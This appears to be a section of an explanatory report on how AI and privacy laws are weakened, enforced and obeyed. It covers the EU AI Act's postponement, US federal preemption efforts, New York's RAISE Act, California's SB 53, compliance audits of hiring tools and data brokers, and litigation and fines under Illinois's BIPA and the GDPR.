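Weiser's last term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide how strictly to enforce the Act. From 2028, the attorney general must report each January how many cases the office has brought and how many companies it has allowed to fix violations. This requirement expires on 1 January 2030, along with the 60-day period for fixing violations, because both are in the same subsection. The public will get two reports unless the legislature changes the date.

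### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

The European Union's AI Act became law on 1 August 2024. Its bans on a few practices have applied since February 2025, and its main duties, which cover high-risk systems, were due to begin later. Those duties require developers to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and design systems that people can oversee.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. That week, a spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission proposed one. The proposal became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

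| High-risk systems | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had wanted the dates to depend partly on when technical standards were ready. Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, so another delay would need another law. That gives companies some reason to start preparing, although the omnibus shows that the EU can pass a delay in about eight months.

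### Systems that never have to comply

Article 111 of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market on the date the duties begin, unless their developer later makes significant changes to the design. According to the omnibus, the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sold one copy before that date can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements.

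Suppose a German developer licenses the first copy of a hiring tool to an employer in November 2027. In 2031 the developer can still sell the same version to hundreds of other employers, and the Act's requirements on training data and human oversight won't protect any of their applicants. A competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 has to meet those requirements.

What the omnibus calls a grace period has no end date for systems sold to private companies. Developers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act's bans apply to both old and new systems.

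The original Act already contained such an exemption, with a cut-off in August 2026. The omnibus postponed the cut-off along with the start dates, which gave developers at least 16 more months to bring exempt products to market.

The exemption may matter less for software than for lifts or X-ray machines, because AI developers revise their products constantly and many will probably make a significant change within a year or two. But the rule gives developers a reason to leave an old design alone or to describe a large change as a small one. Applicants cannot easily find out which version ranked them or when the developer first sold it.

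### Were the missing standards a good enough reason?

The official reason for the delay was that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed. The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, for instance, but doesn't say how accurate a hiring tool has to be or how to measure its accuracy. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in such details, and regulators presume that a company following an official standard complies with the law. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise companies.

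The argument for delay is strong. Without standards, each developer would have had to guess what the law required, and a wrong guess would have hurt a start-up much more than a large company. Applicants would also have gained very little from inconsistent guesses. Starting the duties on time might have encouraged the kind of symbolic compliance that Edelman found in American workplaces.

Missing standards are a reason for the omnibus to delay the duties, but not to permanently exempt products sold in the meantime, because their developers could follow the standards once they exist. A defender of the exemption could reply that product laws often spare older models because redesigning them is expensive. The EU could have addressed that concern by giving those products a later deadline, like the one for public authorities.

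Whether the standards were the real problem should become clearer in December 2027, when the first of the postponed duties are due to begin.

Lobbying is another possible explanation for the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, added up companies' declarations in 2025 and found that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. The total covers every digital law, so it doesn't show how much companies spent on the AI Act. It also doesn't show what the money achieved. The two explanations could both be true, since an industry that wants a delay will get one more easily if it has a good reason to ask.

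### What else the omnibus changed

The omnibus weakened some smaller duties. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must "support the development" of that understanding, but needn't guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. Industrial machinery has moved out of the main high-risk rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component", so the high-risk duties will usually not apply to AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient.

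Parliament and the member states rejected part of the Commission's proposal. A developer whose system falls within a listed sensitive use can avoid the high-risk duties by deciding that the system poses no significant risk, but it must register the system in a public database. The Commission wanted to abolish this registration requirement. The final text keeps it but shortens the form, so journalists and advocacy groups can still see which developers have exempted themselves.

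Other changes strengthen enforcement. The Commission's AI Office will supervise most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This moves oversight of the largest developers from 27 national regulators with very different budgets to a single office. If a company refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay.

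The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and those that generate child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks these bans by selling a system made to produce such material, or a general system from which people can foreseeably and repeatedly get it if the developer has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, less than five months after the EU adopted them.

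Developers of hiring tools, by contrast, will have had more than three years between the Act's entry into force and their first high-risk duty. Part of the difference is technical, since a ban needs less preparation than a system of tests and records, and many developers already had filters for sexual images. The difference is also political. In the winter of 2025–26, xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and few politicians wanted to defend a company's freedom to sell that. A biased ranking tool rarely causes a scandal, because its victims don't know about it.

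On the same day in November 2025, the Commission proposed a second omnibus, which would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The changes would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data without asking permission, and would narrow the definition of personal data. This proposal was more controversial, and Parliament and the member states were still considering it when the AI omnibus became law. If they accept the narrower definition, Europeans will formally keep all their privacy rights but will be able to use them against fewer companies.

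### Washington against the states

The US federal government has tried several ways to get rid of state AI laws. The first was the ten-year moratorium, which the House of Representatives passed by a single vote as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 less than two months later, in July 2025. State officials from both parties had opposed the moratorium, as had children's safety campaigners and musicians worried about imitations of their voices. This was a rare case of very different rights-holders defending one another's laws, much as Weingast's model requires.

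President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* explains that the order sets out a process for discouraging, challenging and possibly preempting state AI laws. The order also set up the task force to sue states, threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money, and criticised Colorado's 2024 Act by name. In March 2026, the administration followed it with a legislative framework for Congress, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

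An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the federal government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The order therefore asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws, and the FTC published a proposal in July 2026. The order's theory is that a state makes a company deceive its customers if it forces the company to alter a truthful output. This argument might succeed against a duty to even out a tool's results between groups, but it seems much weaker against a duty to send a rejected applicant a letter. Courts also don't have to accept an agency's view of which state laws federal law overrides.

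Political pressure can stop a bill before preemption becomes an issue. In Utah, which Republicans control, a Republican legislator sponsored HB 286, the bill on safety plans and whistleblowers. The White House told legislators that it was "unfixable", and the bill failed. Other factors may have contributed, since most bills fail. But a bill dropped under pressure leaves no repealed law or court ruling, so counts of preempted laws will miss it.

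Congress is the only body that could displace many state laws at once. How many the FRONTIER Act would displace depends on whether its final version includes the floor preemption that one of its sponsors proposed after the November 2026 elections. If the federal deadline for reporting safety incidents were 15 days, for example, a floor would override a state deadline of 30 days but leave one of three days in place. A complete ban on state reporting rules would override both. As of early December, the FRONTIER Act was still a bill, and its sponsors could change it again.

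None of these efforts had by itself removed a duty from the main AI laws of Colorado, California or New York. Colorado's own legislature made the cuts to that state's law. But the federal government made at least four attempts in about a year and a half, and it can keep trying, while the states have to defeat each one. Its position is similar to that of the patient company in the earlier example.

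### Laws cut before they began

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It would have barred developers of the most powerful models from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump's executive order, after legislators promised to amend it. New York governors often set this condition. Legislators made the changes early the next year. The amended Act drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It still requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office to oversee them. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027,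 the same day as Colorado's law.

Hochul's amendments brought the Act much closer to California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and has not had any major cuts. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

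SB 53 survived in large part because of what legislators left out of it. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after strong opposition from the industry. SB 53 kept the transparency requirements but dropped the duty of care. A draft from the summer of 2025 still required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed those too.

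The remaining requirements were fairly easy for the largest developers to meet. Several of them already published safety plans voluntarily, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. SB 53 does add a constraint, because a company that quietly abandons its plan now risks a fine. But since those companies can comply so easily, the lack of a repeal campaign doesn't show that California could have kept a more demanding law.

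SB 53 could also weaken through drift. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, some dangerous models may never reach the law's computation threshold. The legislature anticipated this and asked a state department to recommend updated definitions every year, starting in 2027. But only the legislature can adopt them, and every update will give the industry another chance to lobby.

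### How much a few famous laws can show

This handful of laws is a small, non-random sample of the many that American states enact each year, so it can't be used to estimate how often such laws lose force. Journalists and law firms write about laws that companies fight, and companies fight hardest against laws that would cost them money. Dozens of less famous laws may have taken effect on time without anyone trying to change them.

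These cases show that a law can still change after it is signed. They also fit the prediction that a law is weakest between its enactment and the date it takes effect, since Colorado, New York and the EU all made their changes in that period. But governments may also choose that period to make honest corrections, because changing a rule before companies have adapted to it wastes less money.

In Colorado, New York and California, disclosure requirements survived but duties to prevent harm did not. Disclosure requirements cost less to comply with and are easier to defend in court than a vague duty of care. The EU is a partial exception, because its duties to prevent harm are still law and have firm start dates. If they take effect in December 2027 and regulators enforce them, the American pattern will look more like a product of American politics than a general rule about AI laws.

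The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Law | On the books? | In force? | Enforced? | Obeyed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Until 1 January 2027 | On paper, since 30 June 2026 | No | Unknown |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | Yes | Mostly from 1 January 2027 | Barred for now by court order | Too early to tell |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Yes, somewhat narrower | From December 2027 or August 2028, with older systems exempt | Not yet | Too early to tell |
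| EU bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | Yes | Since 2 December 2026 | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, much narrower | From 1 January 2027 | Not yet | Too early to tell |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Since 1 January 2026 | Complaints and lawsuits have begun | Disputed |

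## Compliance audits and experiments

It is too early to check whether companies obey most of the AI laws in Colorado, New York State and the EU. But New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, since July 2023, and several groups of researchers and auditors have examined the results.

### New York City's bias audits

An employer that uses a covered hiring tool must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish information about the audit and notify applicants, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

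The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

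In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits and notices of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that only 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The count can't show that about 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. If two employers use identical software but one gives its recruiters' opinions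 slightly more weight than the software's output, only the other has to post an audit.

Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." An employer with no public audit may not use a covered tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have paid for an audit and hidden it. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did.

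The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One other used hiring tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs because of the law. A job applicant couldn't tell that employer from one that ignored the law.

Colorado's draft rules leave employers less discretion because they usually presume that a tool influenced a decision that matched its ranking. But an employer that stayed silent would have to rebut that presumption only if the attorney general decided to investigate.

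The audits that New York employers publish may give too favourable a picture. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell collection were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers may have good reason to withhold an audit, because publishing it could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more than the city's fines. Those fines can reach $1,500 a day for a violation, or about $550,000 a year.

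Gerchick and colleagues later gathered all the audits they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers don't hide every bad result. But 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and at least one auditor had tested a tool on scores generated by a random-number function. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have broken the law or stopped using the tools.

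### Checking the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for Local Law 144. The agency had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

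Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency had taken the 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers with published audits. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells such audits. The 17 potential violations therefore came from companies that had at least tried to comply, and neither review covered the majority of employers, which had not published audits.

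The Comptroller's staff also tested the city's complaint line. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the agency, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

Six months earlier, the head of the agency had told the city council that the agency had not received many complaints about the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga added that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance even when the phone line works, because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool ranked them, and it is almost no evidence if most callers can't get through.

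The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints and consult technical experts. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. It might investigate some of the potential violations the audit had identified, but it declined to investigate all of them.

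### Writing to data brokers

Data brokers collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. California requires them to register every year. This largely solves New York's problem, because researchers can start from a public list of companies that say the law covers them. Californians can ask a broker to show them their data, delete it or stop selling it.

In late 2024 and early 2025, a researcher living in California asked 454 registered data brokers for any data they held on the researcher. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (Van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that 195 of them, or 43%, never answered. Brokers must reply even if they hold no data, so their silence is much easier to interpret than a New York employer's.

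Some of the same researchers ran a second test in late 2025, this time with two invented Californians. They sent 322 requests to delete data under one name and 358 requests to stop selling it under the other. *Let My Data Go* (Van Kempen, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2026) found that 70% of the brokers never reported the result of the deletion request. This doesn't necessarily mean that brokers had become less responsive since the first test, because some probably treated their online form's confirmation page as a reply, and others may have suspected that the person was fake.

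Some of the replies were also unreliable. About 2.5% of the brokers said they had deleted data about a man who did not exist. Three brokers began sending marketing emails to the invented people, and one sent sample records containing real people's information. Over a fifth of those asked to stop selling data demanded proof of identity, which California's rules forbid for such requests. The two researchers, both computer science students, spent about 45 hours sending all the requests.

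Brokers must also publish yearly figures on the requests they receive. Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, checked the privacy policies of all 522 registered brokers before and after a deadline of 1 July 2025. More brokers reported figures afterward, which suggests the deadline had some effect, but only 9% published everything the law required and 45% published no figures. California can fine a broker $200 a day for failing to register or for deleting data late, but it has no fine for failing to publish these figures.

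The published figures may not be accurate either. The state later released the figures that brokers had filed with it for the same year. Of the 457 brokers the researchers could match, only 27 had published figures identical to those they filed.

California has since tried to make deletion easier. Residents can now file a single request through a state website called DROP, which brokers have had to check at least every 45 days since August 2026. This should save people a lot of work, but neither of van Kempen's tests could show whether brokers then delete the data. Volunteers could test this by requesting deletion and, some months later, asking the same brokers what data they hold.

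### Cookie banners and the companies behind them

Researchers have measured compliance with European privacy law more directly, because they can observe a website's behavior without asking its owner. Websites generally need visitors' consent before tracking them for advertising, under rules that became stricter when the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the consent banners of 680 popular websites in the United Kingdom. Only about 12% met three basic conditions: consent required a clear action, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no optional boxes were ticked in advance. In a further experiment with 40 volunteers, moving the "reject" button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. That sample was small, but *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) also found that design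 strongly affected people's choices, in experiments with over 80,000 visitors to a German website. A company can therefore ask for consent as the law requires and still largely determine the answer through the design of its banner.

Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect My Choice?*, checked what consent cookie banners recorded, which a review of the banners' wording would not reveal. They found 141 websites that registered consent before the visitor had chosen anything and 27 that registered it after the visitor had refused.

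Each of these studies describes websites at a single point in time. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites through 2018. They counted the outside vendors whose technology each site used, for example to show advertisements or measure traffic. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. By the end of the year, the overall drop had disappeared, though a drop persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators scrutinised most.

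The rebound fits the contest view, since website operators seem to have cut back on vendors when they feared enforcement and relaxed when little followed. It could also fit the settlement view. Using a vendor isn't illegal in itself, so operators may have dropped vendors as a precaution and brought them back once they had a lawful way to ask for consent. The banner studies make this explanation less convincing, because many websites were not asking lawfully. On either view, a study that measured vendor use only in the first week would have greatly overestimated the law's lasting effect on it.

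### Crawlers, training data and safety plans

AI developers collect much of their training data with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt. In the EU, such a request can have legal force because copyright owners may opt out of having their works mined for commercial purposes. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. In the United States, the legal effect of ignoring the file is less clear.

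*Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested whether crawlers follow robots.txt instructions. The researchers changed the instructions on their university's websites and recorded the behaviour of 130 self-identified bots over 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. Because the researchers controlled the instructions, they could compare how bots behaved under different rules, which few compliance studies can do. They had much less data on bots that disguised themselves, which may well be the least compliant.

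TollBit reported that the share of AI bRequests that ignored robots.txt rose from about 3% in late 2024 to 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit helps publishers charge AI companies for access, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Its customers may also attract more crawlers than an average website.

Outsiders have an even harder time finding out what developers did with the data. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists twelve topics to cover, such as whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information, but sets no penalty of its own. Early disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic described broad categories of data, such as public web pages and licensed material, but did not list individual datasets, so an illustrator can't tell from them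 whether a company used her drawings.

The EU's AI Act requires more detail. Developers must fill in an official template, where most of them have to name the top 10% of the web domains they collected data from, by amount of content. That would reveal the use of a large newspaper's website but probably not of an illustrator's personal page. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but developers of older models have until August 2027, so a missing summary isn't necessarily a violation yet.

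Before most of these duties began, the Stanford-led *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored how open developers chose to be. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Individual developers didn't necessarily become more secretive, because the 2025 edition changed some questions and added less open companies. The scores still provide a rough baseline for judging whether disclosure improves under the new laws.

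Anyone can check whether a developer has published the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, but the number of published frameworks is weak evidence of the law's effect. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. Many of them had promised to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

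Checking whether a developer follows its framework takes much more information. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were needed only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. As in New York, the company had decided for itself whether the rule applied, but in this case it had also written the rule.

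### Do laws do better than pledges?

A pledge is a useful comparison because a company can break it without penalty. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models for dangers and protecting children. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

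The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% there, and eleven scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it had. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and most of the commitments didn't require them to publish anything. Some of the companies hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behavior, because the company may have been doing the same things before it signed.

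The 53% score for a pledge can't be compared directly with the 9% of data brokers that fully met a legal duty to report, because only the first figure gives partial credit. If brokers also get credit for each of the five kinds of request they must report on, their average is about 46%. On this measure, a legal duty without a fine produced roughly the same result as a pledge. This doesn't show that the law had no effect, because the two groups of companies are very different and brokers did report more after the legal deadline.

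### Documents, conduct and comparisons

Very few of these studies were designed to show whether a rule changed what companies did.

| Study | What the researchers observed | Repeated? | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, on New York employers | Published audits and notices | No | Nothing |
| New York State Comptroller, on the city's enforcement | Agency records and test calls | No | The city's own review |
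| Van Kempen and colleagues, on deletion and opt-outs | Brokers' replies and request forms | No | Nothing |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues, on brokers' reports | Published figures and request forms | Figures only | The same brokers before a deadline |
| Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, on websites | Vendors in use | Yes | The same websites before the GDPR |
| Kim, Bock and colleagues, on crawlers | Visits to web pages | Yes | The same bots under other instructions |
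| Wang and colleagues, on White House pledges | Published documents | No | Nothing |

The studies also tend to cover the companies that are easiest to find. The Comptroller reviewed employers that had posted audits, Gueorguieva and colleagues studied brokers that had registered, and the crawler experiment could reliably track only bots that identified themselves. Companies that are harder to find probably comply less, so these results may overstate compliance. The Cornell students, however, may have undercounted compliance, because they didn't submit applications and so couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

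A test of the Denver accountant's right would have to go further than theirs. If researchers sent realistic applications to 300 Colorado employers in the spring of 2027 and recorded which ones sent a letter after a rejection, they would still need to know which employers had used a ranking tool. Only the employers and their software suppliers could reliably tell them, and a university can't demand their records as the attorney general could.

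## Enforcement actions and lawsuits

Unlike researchers, courts can make a company hand over its records. Illinois has the longest history of people suing over data that AI systems use.

### Illinois lets people sue

In 2007 Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt, and people feared it would sell its customers' fingerprints along with its other assets. Illinois legislators responded in 2008 with the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Under BIPA, before a company collects a person's fingerprint or facial measurements, it must tell them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written consent. If it doesn't, they can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or intentionally, plus legal fees.

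Hardly anyone used BIPA in its first seven years. In 2015 lawyers filed class actions against Facebook and other companies that recognised faces in photographs. A year later Senator Terry Link, who had sponsored the Act, proposed exempting scans made from photographs, which would have undermined those cases. Privacy groups protested and Link dropped the proposal.

The Illinois Supreme Court then widened companies' liability. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass, and the court held that his mother could sue without showing that the violation had harmed him. In 2023 the court gave people five years to sue under any part of the Act. Two weeks later, in *Cothron v. White Castle*, it ruled 4–3 that a company commits a new violation every time it scans someone without consent. White Castle, a burger chain whose staff scanned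 their fingerprints to see their payslips, estimated it could owe more than $17 billion for about 9,500 workers. The court replied that trial judges could award less, and invited the legislature to look at the problem.

### What Facebook and Clearview gave up

Facebook settled its case for $650 million, after a judge had objected to an earlier offer of $550 million. About 6.9 million people were eligible, so even the minimum award would have totaled $6.9 billion. Facebook paid about 9% of that, or roughly eight days of its 2020 profit. About 1.6 million people filed claims and received about $400 each.

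In November 2021, nine months after the judge approved the settlement, Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face data of more than a billion people worldwide. It was also under pressure from a 2019 federal privacy order that restricted its use of face recognition. In October 2024 its parent company, Meta, began testing the technology again, to catch adverts that misuse celebrities' faces and to help people regain access to locked accounts. These uses can be lawful if people consent, but Facebook's withdrawal was evidently a business decision that it could reverse.

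Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face search engine for the police. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it on behalf of groups including survivors of domestic violence, and in 2022 Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the United States. It also agreed not to serve the Illinois police for five years, until 2027.

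A separate class action sought money, but Clearview couldn't have paid anything close to the statutory damages. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gives the people whose faces Clearview copied a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million on an early 2024 valuation. They will therefore gain financially if its business does well. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia had objected to the settlement, partly because it didn't require Clearview to change its conduct.

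Other companies have complied by keeping products out of Illinois. In 2018, Google didn't offer Illinois users a feature that matched selfies to faces in paintings. When Amazon introduced face recognition for its Ring doorbells in late 2025, it left Illinois out too. These decisions are better evidence than the settlements that the right binds developers, because the companies gave up customers before anyone had sued over the product.

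### One company's exposure before and after 2024

In August 2024 Illinois amended BIPA so that a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same data from her by the same method. The table applies the $1,000 award to two hypothetical companies. The first runs a warehouse where 100 workers clock in and out by fingerprint for 500 working days, for a total of 100,000 scans. The second is a developer that scans one photograph of each of a million Illinois residents.

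| Company | Most it could owe before the amendment | Most it could owe now |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | $100 million | $100,000 |
| Developer | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The amendment cut the warehouse's potential liability by 99.9% and left the developer's unchanged, so employers got most of the relief. The warehouse still has a good reason to comply. If consent forms cost it $20 per worker, or $2,000 in all, complying is cheaper whenever the chance of a lawsuit is above 2%.

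By the earlier standard for telling erosion from repair, this change looks mostly like repair. The legislature changed how damages add up because they could bankrupt a company out of all proportion to the violation, but it kept the duty to get consent and the right to sue.

Applying the amendment to people who had already sued is harder to justify. Federal trial judges in Illinois disagreed about whether it covered those people. In April 2026, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it did, which sharply reduced the value of pending claims. Illinois state courts don't have to follow that interpretation.

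### Texas waited thirteen years

Texas has had a similar law since 2009, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. No attorney general filed a case until February 2022, when Ken Paxton sued Meta. By then Facebook had announced that it was shutting down its system.

The Texas case still cost Meta $1.4 billion in a 2024 settlement. A year later Google paid Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims over face and voice data along with other privacy complaints. Meta's settlements worked out to about $45 per resident in Texas and $50 in Illinois, but the Texas money went to the state.

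Two states are too few to prove that private lawsuits work better, and Google also kept its painting feature out of Texas, years before the state had sued anyone. Still, the comparison suggests that a public enforcer can recover as much as private lawyers once it acts, but that people may wait a very long time for it to do so. Like people in Texas, the accountant in Denver depends on a public enforcer, but the maximum penalty in her case is much smaller.

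### European fines, imposed and collected

The GDPR lets regulators fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The first big case against an AI developer began in March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding a privacy notice, a form people could use to object to training on their data, and an age check.

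In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for not telling people clearly enough about it. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was almost twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled the fine about fifteen months later, in March 2026, so it raised no money. The temporary order, by contrast, changed the product within a month.

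Clearview has been even harder to fine.

| Developer | Regulator | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Italy, 2024 | €15 million | A court annulled it in 2026 |
| Clearview | Italy, Greece and France, 2022 | €20 million each | France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied |
| Clearview | Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | Clearview called the decision unlawful and unenforceable |
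| Clearview | United Kingdom, 2022 | £7.5 million | One tribunal overturned it in 2023, and a higher one sided with the regulator in 2025 |

The EU fines on Clearview total almost €96 million. The company has no office in the EU and says European law doesn't apply to it. The privacy group noyb says Clearview has ignored the fines, and in October 2025 the group filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers.

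Large companies with European offices can't do that, but they can appeal. The law firm DLA Piper counted about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines between 2018 and January 2026. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, imposed more than €4 billion of that and had collected only about €20 million of it, or half a percent. Under Irish law, the regulator can't collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and appeals can take years.

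Companies may eventually pay most of the Irish fines, but delay makes a fine cheaper if the company owes no interest. For the patient company in the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a fine due in five years is equivalent to paying 59% of it today. For the impatient company, with a factor of 0.7, the figure is 17%.

### An old rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but even then she can generally contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. European law has contained a version of this rule since 1995, and for most of that time it had little effect. Companies could say that a person had made the final decision, or that another company had.

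The EU's Court of Justice largely rejected the second excuse in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency Schufa gave her a poor score. Schufa argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to get the score explained, because the bank couldn't explain it and Schufa wouldn't have had to. The same reasoning could apply to the developer of a hiring tool, whereas the Denver accountant can demand an explanation only from the employer.

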